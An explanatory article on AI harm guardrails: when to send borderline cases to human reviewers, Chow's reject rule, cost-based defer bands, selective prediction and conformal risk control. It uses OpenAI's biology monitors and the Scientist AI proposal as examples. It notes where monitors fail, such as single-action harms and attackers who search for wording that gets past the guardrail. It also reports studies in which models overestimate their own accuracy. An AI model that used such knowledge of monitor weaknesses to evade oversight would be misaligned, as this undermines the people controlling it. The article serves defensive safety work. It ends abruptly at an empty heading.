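# Sending borderline AI harm judgments to human experts: abstention and learned deferral

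## What it means to hand a harm judgment to a person

Companies that offer AI systems to the public commonly put a guardrail around them, software that allows or blocks each request, answer or proposed action. A typical guardrail gives each case a harm score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the chance that it will contribute to a defined serious harm, such as a biological attack. The designer picks a cut-off, and the guardrail blocks cases that score above it and allows the rest. A question about how vaccines work might score close to 0 and be allowed. A request for help in slipping an order past DNA suppliers' screening might score 0.97 and be blocked. Many requests score in between, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can both ask why a virus culture keeps dying. Some systems send such cases to a human expert, the reviewer, instead of allowing or blocking them.

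The cut-off is hard to justify because there is no record of the worst harms to test it against. Nobody can look up, for example, how many of the cases that scored 0.3 ended in a pandemic. Reactor engineers list the ways a plant can fail and assign each a probability, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this method presumes failures that people can specify in advance, so it fits general-purpose AI in open-ended settings poorly. Heavy testing also has limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two hypotheses about a system, one with twice the harm rate of the other, and calculated that 100,000 independent trials without a harmful result cannot even halve the odds of the worse hypothesis if its harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Extrapolation helps somewhat. When *Forecasting Rare Language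 Model Behaviors* (2025) used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is still a wide margin for placing a cut-off, and a forecast of how often a model gives a forbidden answer does not show how often such an answer leads to harm. A designer who cannot show where the line belongs therefore has reason to send cases near it to a person. Experts have no record of past catastrophes either, so the gain depends on what they know that the software does not. Whether they judge rare catastrophes better than models is a separate empirical question.

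### Refusing, abstaining, deferring and reviewing

A system that refuses a request has judged it unacceptable. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse explicit requests for help with bioweapons. For dual-use questions, where the same answer could serve medicine or an attack, the models give high-level information and leave out actionable steps.

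A system abstains when it declines to rule on a case, which statisticians call the reject option. Whether abstaining is cautious depends on what happens to the request by default. A chatbot that stays silent usually does no damage, but a program that sorts emergency calls may leave someone without an ambulance if it does the same.

Deferral is abstention in which the case goes to a named decision-maker. In its strict form, nothing happens until that person rules, so the requester has to wait, but the ruling can still prevent the act. Review after the act doesn't delay the requester, but the reviewer can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat, for instance by closing an account.

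The person who decides need not be an expert. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and acts on them, asks its user for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI reports in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that the agent asked on 91% of relevant actions and on 100% of financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Asking the user protects them from the agent's mistakes, but it does nothing against a user who means harm, so in that case someone else has to decide.

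### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse divide the work between software and people. In June 2025, OpenAI said that monitors run on every product that uses its most advanced models. If the filters flag a response as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, followed by human review "when needed".

The card for ChatGPT agent, published a month later, describes the steps. A fast classifier screens all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools, for content about biology. It passes that content to a slower reasoning model, which assigns the response to a category in a taxonomy of biological threats. One category covers weaponization, for which OpenAI sees hardly any legitimate use. Another covers dual-use help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification or spread of a self-replicating biological agent, and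 a third covers general scientific explanation. The category determines whether the user sees the response.

Human reviewers make decisions about accounts. OpenAI combines automated scans of conversations with human review by biothreat experts, bans users who try to build a biological threat, and in extreme cases may notify the police. It tested this procedure on two days of traffic from specialists it had recruited to attack the safeguards. Every active attacker landed in the high-risk queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test could not measure how many ordinary biologists would also end up in the queue.

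OpenAI still used this arrangement when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same pair of models and, for higher-risk uses, additional classifiers that read Astra's internal activity while it writes. When that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check confirms the harm or clears the answer. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". The outcome can be closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or a ban.

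In this pipeline, quick software passes doubtful content to slower software before the answer goes out, and a human reviewer judges the account afterwards. That order makes sense for the threat OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI analyzed how an attacker might obtain and modify a respiratory virus and concluded that the attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so a ban issued after a few bad exchanges can still come well before any harm. OpenAI concedes that the analysis is sensitive to its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. The reasoning also does not apply to harms completed by a single action, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records, because a review of the account would come too late. Human judgment is blunt even when it comes in time, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers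 do similar work.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would estimate an explicit probability of harm, whereas OpenAI's reasoning model assigns a category. The system, called a Scientist AI, would be trained to explain the world and never to pursue goals in it. One use would be to check the actions of another, less trustworthy AI. The Scientist AI would first work out the plausible readings of a safety rule, then estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Because violating one plausible reading is enough, a vague rule makes rejection more likely.

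The proposal also allows for uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the estimated probability of harm is 0.008, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.03. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail apply a more conservative threshold, which the action would probably fail. The guardrail would also reject requests that rest on contradictory or nearly impossible premises, because a probability conditional on something that almost never happens is unreliable and a clever system could exploit it. For ambiguous or high-risk cases, the guardrail can "escalate a query or defer to humans". The proposal does not specify which cases those are or who the humans would be.

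The version of July 2026 replaces the plain threshold with a comparison. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the system estimate the probability of a harmful event twice, once supposing that it releases its answer (p₁) and once supposing that it withholds it (p₀). It then computes the rise in the log-odds of harm:

rise = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

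If the rise reaches a set value α, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of an answer, which can trigger a safe fallback. Sending the case to a reviewer would be one such fallback. A second limit caps the risk accumulated over the whole deployment, because the risks from many releases can add up even if each stays under α.

Log-odds measure relative change, which has strange effects when harms are rare. With α = 1, the system withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to ten in a million, because the log-odds rise by about 2.3. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 11%, because the log-odds rise by only about 0.11, although this answer adds roughly a thousand times as much probability of harm. The paper also puts a floor under very small probabilities so that the odds stay finite. With a floor above ten in a million,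 the first answer would show no rise, and the system would release it too. The choice of floor therefore matters as much as the choice of α for the harms that worry people most.

Bengio and colleagues' scheme assumes that withholding is the conservative option, and the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk. The scheme also requires people to define the harmful event, which the paper treats as a normative decision and does not try to settle.

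### An invented example

A guardrail's performance depends heavily on how rare the harm is. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its scorer flags 9 of those 10 and 0.1% of the harmless requests.

| Requests per day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
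| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of all requests that are truly harmful, is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. The scorer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Each day it makes one miss, a harmful request that it treats as harmless, and about 1,000 false alarms, harmless requests that it treats as harmful. Only 9 of the 1,009 flagged requests, or 0.9%, are harmful, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same scorer would flag 9,000 harmful and 990 harmless requests, and about 90% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a scorer that never flagged anything would make 10 errors a day, while this one makes 1,001.

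On a test set of hard cases labelled by biology experts, the reasoning model that serves as a monitor in ChatGPT agent caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, missing about one case in six, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it accepts more false alarms in order to have fewer misses. The miss rate is some guide to difficult cases in general, but the 64.7% holds only for that test set's mixture of dangerous and harmless examples. In daily traffic, where dangerous content is presumably much rarer, a smaller share of the monitor's flags would be correct.

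A scorer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among all cases with a harm score of 0.2, one in five should turn out harmful. If the scorer in the example gave each flagged request a score of 0.9, it would be badly calibrated, because fewer than 1% of them are harmful and a calibrated scorer would give them about 0.009 on average. Calibration alone does not make a scorer useful. One that gave every request a score of 0.00001 would match the base rate but could not tell any two requests apart. Calibration is also very hard to confirm at the low end. About one unflagged request in a million is harmful, and by Kaur's formula it would take a sample of about 1.4 million requests with no harmful case to double the odds that the true rate is half that. That is more than a day's traffic, and someone would have to judge every request correctly.

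A review also carries a penalty of 1 unit, blocking a harmless request carries 10, and missing a harmful one carries 1,000 if the harm is serious and 1,000,000 if it is catastrophic. Only the ratios matter, so missing a catastrophe is as bad as wrongly blocking 100,000 requests, and missing a serious harm is as bad as wrongly blocking 100. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act draw a comparable line, counting a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

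The reviewer in the example catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. The example assumes that these rates also hold for flagged requests, which is generous, since flagged requests may be harder to judge. If the service has enough staff to review all 1,009 flagged requests, the reviewers stop 7.2 of the 9 harmful ones on an average day and wrongly block 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged request without review would miss 1 harmful request a day and wrongly block 1,000 harmless ones. Review cuts the wrong blocks to 50 but raises the misses to 2.8, including the 1 that the scorer didn't flag.

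## When asking a person costs less than deciding: the reject option

Review would give the service in the example fewer wrong blocks but more misses, so error counts alone can't determine whether it should send its 1,009 flagged requests to reviewers. Someone has to decide how many wrong blocks are as bad as one miss. The service can then assign a loss to each outcome and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1957) used this approach for character-recognition machines, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The resulting rule for when to abstain is known as Chow's rule, and much of the later work on abstention starts from it or from Chow's fuller 1970 account.

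### A reviewer who never errs

Take a request that is harmful with probability p. Let L be the cost of missing a harmful request, b the cost of blocking a harmless one and d the cost of a review. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the three possible actions have these expected costs:

- allow: pL
- block: (1 − p)b
- ask: d

Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above d/L, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − d/b. The range between those two values is the defer band. With d = 1 and b = 10, as in the example, the band runs from 0.001 to 0.9 for a serious harm (L = 1,000) and from 0.000001 to 0.9 for a catastrophe (L = 1,000,000). The flagged requests, at about 0.009, fall inside both bands, so a perfect reviewer should see all of them. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the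 same limits for any two-way decision in which the two kinds of error have different losses.

If both kinds of error cost the same, the rule needs only one threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used prices from commercial content moderation and estimated the cost of an error from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so under the formula the software's answer should be accepted whenever it is more than 36% likely to be right. On their validation data the best threshold was nearer 50%, which suggests that the scores were not exact probabilities. If a serious harm costs 1,000 times as much as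 a review, the software needs to be 99.9% sure that a request is harmless before allowing it without review. For a catastrophe that costs a million times as much as a review, it needs to be 99.9999% sure.

A defer band exists only if asking costs less than bL/(b + L), which is about 9.9 units for a serious harm. Otherwise, one of the two automatic actions always has a lower expected cost. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes from 768 patient records and tried seven sets of costs, keeping the cost of a rejection fixed. In four of them, rejecting was never worthwhile. In the other three, where errors cost more, the band widened from scores of 0.20–0.25 to scores of 0.10–0.90. At the highest error costs, the system declined to diagnose 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones. The test set had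 only about 77 patients, so these percentages are rough, but they show how much work a cost rule can pass on when errors cost much more than rejections.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Tortorella's prices treat a rejected case as settled for a fixed fee. A case that goes to a person can still go wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches a share s of harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones. Asking then costs

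d + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fb

The middle term is the price of the reviewer's misses and the last term is the price of the reviewer's wrong blocks. Comparing this with pL and with (1 − p)b gives the new edges:

lower edge = (d + fb) / (sL + fb)

upper edge = [(1 − f)b − d] / [(1 − s)L + (1 − f)b]

Doctors face the same problem when they can treat a patient, leave the patient alone or order a test that is sometimes wrong. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) write both thresholds in terms of a test's error rates and cost. Replacing treatment with blocking in their formulas gives the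 two formulas above. In the example, s is 0.8 and f is 0.05.

| | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm (L = 1,000) | 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.0019 to 0.041 |
| Catastrophe (L = 1,000,000) | 0.000001 to 0.9 | 0.0000019 to 0.0000425 |

The lower edge barely moves, but the upper edge falls a long way. A perfect reviewer never releases a harmful request, so L does not affect the upper edge. If the reviewer misses one harmful request in five, the expected cost of asking includes L, and a larger L lowers the probability of harm at which blocking has a lower expected cost than asking.

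For a serious harm, sending the flagged requests to the reviewer still costs least. Allowing all 1,009 would cost 9,000 units a day and blocking them all would cost 10,000. Review costs about 3,300: 1,009 for the reviews, 500 for wrong blocks and 1,800 for the harmful requests that the reviewer lets through. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most at the probability where the two actions without a test cost the same. For a serious harm that probability is 0.0099, close to the flagged requests' 0.009. There, asking saves (s − f) × bL/(b + L) − d, so the reviewer's value depends on the gap between the share of harmful requests they catch (s) and the share of harmless ones they block (f). A reviewer who caught 80% of harmful requests but also blocked 75% of harmless ones would not be worth the fee at any harm score.

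If the harm is a catastrophe, the service should block the flagged requests without asking anyone. The loss from blocking is still 10,000 units a day, while the loss from review is about 1,800,000, nearly all of it from the 1.8 harmful requests that the reviewer lets through. A "harmless" verdict from this reviewer cuts the odds of harm to about a fifth, so roughly 1 in 530 of the cleared requests is still harmful. Without a reviewer, the service should block any request with a risk of harm above about 1 in 100,000. The cleared requests are far riskier than that, so no verdict could justify releasing them. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso, makes the same point about blood tests, which are worth doing only if the result could change the treatment.

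A fallible reviewer should therefore have less power to release flagged requests as the potential harm gets worse. For review to be worthwhile when that harm is catastrophic, the reviewer in the example would have to catch more than 99.9% of harmful requests. We would have to measure real reviewers' performance to know whether they come close to that.

Using several reviewers could in principle cost less than blocking everything, even though using one would not. Suppose six reviewers see a flagged request in turn, and the service releases it only if all six clear it. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1 in 15,000 harmful requests gets past all six, and the daily cost is about 8,500 units, somewhat less than blocking everything. Four reviewers would not be enough. But Böttcher and Felder, who also assume independent tests, warn that results may be correlated in practice, and reviewers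 who read the same misleading text are likely to make the same mistake. If more than about 1 in 4,400 harmful requests got past the whole panel, blocking everything would cost less.

All of this depends on the service being able to refuse. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyzes a junior AI agent that cannot leave a task undone. It must either finish the task or pass it to a senior agent that is right with probability q. At the final step, the junior agent should pass the task on if its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where γ is the price of using the senior agent and L is the loss from an error. As L grows, this threshold rises towards q, so higher stakes always favor asking. A guardrail is in a similar position when refusing is dangerous, for example when the request may come from someone trying to treat a poisoning.

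### The unverified number moves to the edges

The defer band has two cut-offs to defend, although sending uncertain cases to a person was supposed to spare the designer from defending even one that nobody can check. For a catastrophe and a fallible reviewer, the designer has to tell requests that are harmful once in 100,000 times, which go to a person, from those harmful less than once in 530,000 times or more than once in 23,500. By Kaur's formula, about 740,000 independent trials without a harmful result would only halve the odds that a group of requests is harmful at the lower cut-off rate rather than at half that rate. For a serious but not catastrophic harm, the cut-offs are about a thousand times higher and much easier to check.

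Some guardrails handle borderline cases by a fixed rule. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of Aegis-Guard, both trained on a dataset that labels some content "needs caution". The Defensive version treats that content as unsafe and the Permissive version treats it as safe, and neither sends it to a human reviewer. Without a reviewer, Defensive is the right choice if the chance of harm in such content exceeds b/(b + L), and Permissive is right otherwise, so choosing between them implies a view about how bad a miss is.

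### When nobody knows what a catastrophe costs

One objection is that L is made up. Hu raises a version of this, calling the table of costs a possible "source of subjectivity". We can test the objection by varying L and seeing when the decision changes. The table gives the daily cost of handling the flagged requests.

| Cost of a miss (L) | Allow all | Block all | Fallible reviewer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
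| 100 | 900 | 10,000 | 1,689 | Allow |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 3,309 | Review |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19,509 | Block |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,801,509 | Block |

Review has the lowest expected cost when L is between about 210 and 4,700, so a designer does not need to decide whether a miss costs 500 or 3,000. At L = 1,000,000, blocking is the better choice, and the estimate of L would have to be more than 200 times too high to change that. Review would also become the better choice if b, the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, were about 1,900 instead of 10. Someone who thinks that guardrails seriously hold back vaccine research could argue for a higher b, but would have to justify an increase that large to change the decision.

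The objection is stronger where L could plausibly fall on either side of 4,700. Suppose a certain type of request usually leads to a serious harm, with L at 1,000, but occasionally leads to a catastrophe. Expected cost depends on the average of L, which a few catastrophes dominate. If more than about 1 miss in 270 would turn out to be catastrophic, the average rises above 4,700 and the service should block. Uncertainty about the size of the harm therefore pushes the designer towards blocking rather than leaving the choice open, and anyone who finds this too strict has to dispute the 1 in 270 figure or reject expected cost as the standard.

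A designer who sets a threshold without naming L still implies a value for it. A guardrail that blocks every request with a harm probability above 0.01 treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a wrong block, because that is the only ratio for which a threshold of 0.01 minimizes expected loss. If the harm is a pandemic, few people would defend that ratio once they saw it. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for working backward from chosen thresholds to the "equivalent" costs that would justify them. Hu analyzes a limit of this method. When a system can abstain, different tables of costs can produce the same decisions, so you cannot recover every cost from the thresholds.

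### Wrong scores

Chow's rule assumes the probability is known. Tortorella points out that exact probabilities are extremely hard to obtain in practice, and the rule can go badly wrong without them. If the scorer in the example gave every flagged request a harm score of 0.9, a service guarding against serious harm would block them all, because 0.9 is above its band. That would cost 10,000 units a day instead of about 3,300. Such errors are easier to make when the harm would be catastrophic, because the whole band is narrower than 0.00005 and a scoring error of 0.0001 can move a request across it.

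Experiments suggest that language models do not apply anything like Chow's rule unless trained to. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that type of case, then asked it to act on its own answer or escalate the decision to a human. The accuracy threshold at which a model escalated half of its decisions was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. Two models escalated so readily that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Without the accuracy hint, the models mostly overestimated their own accuracy. Their estimates ran from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

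Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models and hardly affected others. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, it made the lower-cost choice 64% of the time, up from 62% without the stated costs. Also letting it reason at length raised this to 79%. Training it on worked examples of the cost calculation raised it to almost 100%, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But the calculation requires an accuracy figure, and when they removed the hint that supplied one, the trained model made numbers up and got about 84% right. In training, errors cost at most 50 times as much as an escalation, far below the million-to-one ratio in the catastrophe example. They also defined the right answer as whatever the human had decided, so the human in their setup could not be wrong.

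### Ambiguity and novelty

A system may abstain because a case falls where harmful and harmless cases overlap, or because the case is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx et al. (2024), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity rejection.

Researchers and would-be attackers use nearly the same words to ask why a virus culture keeps dying. More training data would give a more precise estimate of the share of askers who are attackers, but it would not help the scorer tell the two groups apart. A reviewer can help only by learning something the scorer did not know, such as whether the requester works at a registered laboratory or what else the account has asked. Bachar and colleagues divide uncertain moderation cases by cause. They send cases with incomplete evidence to a senior reviewer and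 use cases the rules do not cover to change the rules, since another opinion on the same unclear rule would not settle much.

A request that relies on a laboratory technique published after the scorer's training would be a novel case. The scorer may give it 0.000001 because nothing in the request resembles the harmful examples it was trained on. The cost rule would then allow the request, even though there is little evidence behind the score. Hu describes a separate rejection for such cases, which earlier work on pattern recognition based on how far a case lies from the typical members of every class. New data can make these cases familiar to the scorer, and a specialist who knows the technique may already be able to judge the request. But most unusual requests are harmless, and a filter that sent every unfamiliar request to a person would also send recipes in rare languages. The designer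 also has no trustworthy p to compare with the cost of asking and has to use a cautious guess, much as Bengio and colleagues would apply a stricter threshold when an estimate is uncertain.

### Limiting errors instead of pricing them

Many organizations would rather set a tolerable error rate than a cost for each review, and they can do so within Chow's framework. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating the goal. The first, which Chow used, assigns a cost to each rejection and minimizes the total cost. The second caps the selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the system decides itself (or their average cost, if errors have different costs), and maximizes coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself. The third fixes the coverage and minimizes the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that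 the same kind of strategy is optimal for all three. It chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost and rejects the case if that cost is above a threshold.

Suppose a system keeps a case with a 3% chance of error and rejects one with a 1% chance. Swapping them would lower its error rate without changing its coverage, so the original choice was not optimal. An optimal system therefore keeps the cases with the lowest chance of error first, and the three goals differ only in how they set the point where it stops. A limit on the number of rejections therefore corresponds to a penalty for each one. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this in a training method that trains classifiers with different penalties for abstaining and finds the penalty that matches the limit by binary search.

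An error cap can be looser than it looks because it applies to an average. The system may decide some cases itself even when their individual risk is well above the cap, if enough safe cases balance them. The problem is worse when harm is rare. The service in the example could allow every request and still meet a limit of 1 error per 100,000, because only 10 of its 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A cap on harm has to weight misses by the harm they cause or apply to harmful requests separately.

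The proof by Franc and colleagues also assumes that every rejection costs the same. With the fallible reviewer, sending a harmless request for review costs 1.5 units on average, while sending a seriously harmful one costs 201. Hu's more general rule allows for that difference, but a cap on selective risk doesn't account for the reviewer at all. When the service sends its flagged requests to reviewers, it decides the other 99.9% itself and misses 1 harmful request among them, a selective risk of about one in a million. That figure excludes the 1.8 harmful requests that the reviewers release each day.

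## Selective prediction: what can be guaranteed about the cases the system keeps

Any safety guarantee for the service in the example has to start with the requests it decides without a person. Statistical methods can derive such a guarantee from a sample of labelled cases. They work when errors are fairly common and future cases resemble the sample, but catastrophic misuse meets neither condition.

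### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose an operator has ten past requests and knows which were harmful. The guardrail calls a request harmful if its harm score is above 0.5 and harmless otherwise, and its confidence grows with the score's distance from 0.5. The table lists the requests in order of decreasing confidence. The last column gives the selective risk if the system decides that request and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

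| Coverage | Harm score | Verdict | Truth | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | harmless | harmless | 0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | harmful | harmful | 0% |
| 30% | 0.03 | harmless | harmless | 0% |
| 40% | 0.95 | harmful | harmful | 0% |
| 50% | 0.08 | harmless | harmful | 20% |
| 60% | 0.88 | harmful | harmful | 17% |
| 70% | 0.20 | harmless | harmless | 14% |
| 80% | 0.70 | harmful | harmless | 25% |
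| 90% | 0.35 | harmless | harmless | 22% |
| 100% | 0.55 | harmful | harmless | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk–coverage curve. An operator who tolerates no errors in this sample can let the system decide four requests, and one who tolerates 15% can let it decide seven. Selective risk falls between 50% and 70% coverage because the system adds two correct verdicts, so its one error, on a harmful request that scored 0.08, becomes a smaller share of the total.

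The curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks the cases, so the same classifier can have a good curve with one score and a bad curve with another. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two scores for a network that sorts photographs into categories. One was the network's probability for its top answer. The other came from running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers varied. When the system decided 60% of the photographs, its error rate on them was about 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. A score can rank cases well without being calibrated, so this approach requires less of the score than the cost rule does.

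### A threshold with a guarantee

A curve drawn from a small sample is weak evidence. The system made no errors on its four most confident verdicts, but a system that was wrong half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row right. At 95% confidence, four correct verdicts show only that the error rate is below about 53%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this uncertainty when choosing the threshold. The operator supplies a classifier, a confidence score, a random sample of labelled cases, a target error rate, and an accepted probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure then runs as follows.

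1. Sort the sample by confidence and put the threshold at the middle case.
2. Count the n cases above the threshold and the k errors among them.
3. Find b, the error rate at which a sample of n cases would contain k errors or fewer with probability only δ. It solves the equation Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

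A lucky sample could mislead the operator at any step, so the procedure divides δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for a sample of 5,000. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the true selective risk is no higher than the final b. This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, although the system may then have to abstain often or miss its target. It requires the sample and the future cases to be independent draws from the same source.

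Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, using about 5,000 labelled pictures and δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the system decided 79% of a separate test set and got 0.92% of those pictures wrong. They report a bound of 0.99%, but their formula seems to give a weaker one. The system kept about 3,900 of the labelled pictures and got roughly 31 wrong. A system with a true error rate of 0.99% would make that few errors more than one time in ten, but the limit set by δ is one in a thousand. Dividing δ among the procedure's 13 steps gives a bound nearer 1.5%. The measured error rate still met the target, and errors were common enough for a test set to confirm this.

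The procedure takes a finished classifier and adds a threshold. Two years later, *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trained the classifier and the rejection rule together, so that the network concentrated on the cases it would keep. The training loss adds a penalty to the selective risk whenever coverage falls below a chosen level, as Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*. An extra output, used only in training, has to classify every case, because otherwise the network ignores part of the data too early and overfits the rest. SelectiveNet improved the risk–coverage curve on several datasets, but an operator who wants a guarantee still has to calibrate the threshold on fresh cases.

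### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler procedure with a different promise. The operator defines a loss for each case, with a maximum B, and a setting λ that makes the system more conservative as it rises. The loss must never increase when λ does. For a guardrail, the loss could be 1 when the system passes a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and a higher λ could mean a lower harm score at which the system stops passing requests. The operator then picks the smallest λ for which

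(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the n calibration cases at that setting and α is the tolerated average loss. The added B stands for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet, and assumes the worst about it. If the next case is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. It means that shuffling the calibration cases and the future case together would not change their joint probability.

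The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a 10% cap on the share of a growth that the software misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 points, so many single splits must have ended above 10%. An operator who calibrates and deploys once gets the result of a single split, which may be above the cap. Geifman and El-Yaniv's kind of guarantee suits that operator better, because it limits the chance that a single calibration sample leads to an error rate above the cap.

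The B term in the bound sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even with no misses on n calibration examples, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a cap of one harmful pass per million requests takes 999,999 calibration requests without a miss. An operator can instead cap the share of harmful requests that get through. A 10% cap takes 9 harmful examples without a miss, and a 1% cap takes 99. This is far less work, but the examples have to be exchangeable with future attacks.

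Selective risk does not fit the method as it stands, since it can rise when the system becomes more cautious. In the table above, it rises from 14% to 20% as coverage shrinks from 70% to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then exceed α by almost any amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, repairs this by measuring how far the threshold moves when one calibration case drops out. If K is the largest such move, counted in ranks, the selective risk stays below

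α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where E[K] is the expected value of K, which the operator can estimate by resampling the data. With a cap of 1%, 10,000 cases and an expected move of five ranks, the addition is about 0.1 percentage points, which few operators would mind. With a cap of one in a million, a million cases and an expected move of one rank, the addition is two in a million, twice the cap itself.

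A cap on the risk per case also does not limit the total, so Bengio and colleagues limit the accumulated risk as well. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the expected risk per deployed case from the expected total over all deployed cases. If traffic in the example grew tenfold and the rate of harm stayed the same, the service would still meet the per-case cap but would let through ten harmful requests a day instead of one.

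### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees concern an average over the population that supplied the sample. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold to keep the error rate on multiple-choice questions under 10%, then moderately changed the proportions of the question groups. The error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

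Their remedy gives each group its own threshold, organizes the groups in a tree by topic and difficulty, and makes each test stricter to account for the number of groups. On one benchmark, the two better models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a second benchmark, one of the two abstained on every question. A guardrail could use the same method to keep good results on recipes and homework from hiding errors on virology questions. But someone has to define the groups in advance, and each group needs enough labelled cases of its own.

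A guarantee can still hold after ordinary changes in the data. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, calibrated a system that consults web search, then repeated the searches about three months later. On two sets of 2,000 questions, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, ignoring order, but their quality had not changed, and the error rate stayed under every cap they tried. An attacker who looks for wording that gets past the guardrail can break the guarantee, because the search shifts the cases toward ones the guardrail gets wrong.

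### Language models that may abstain

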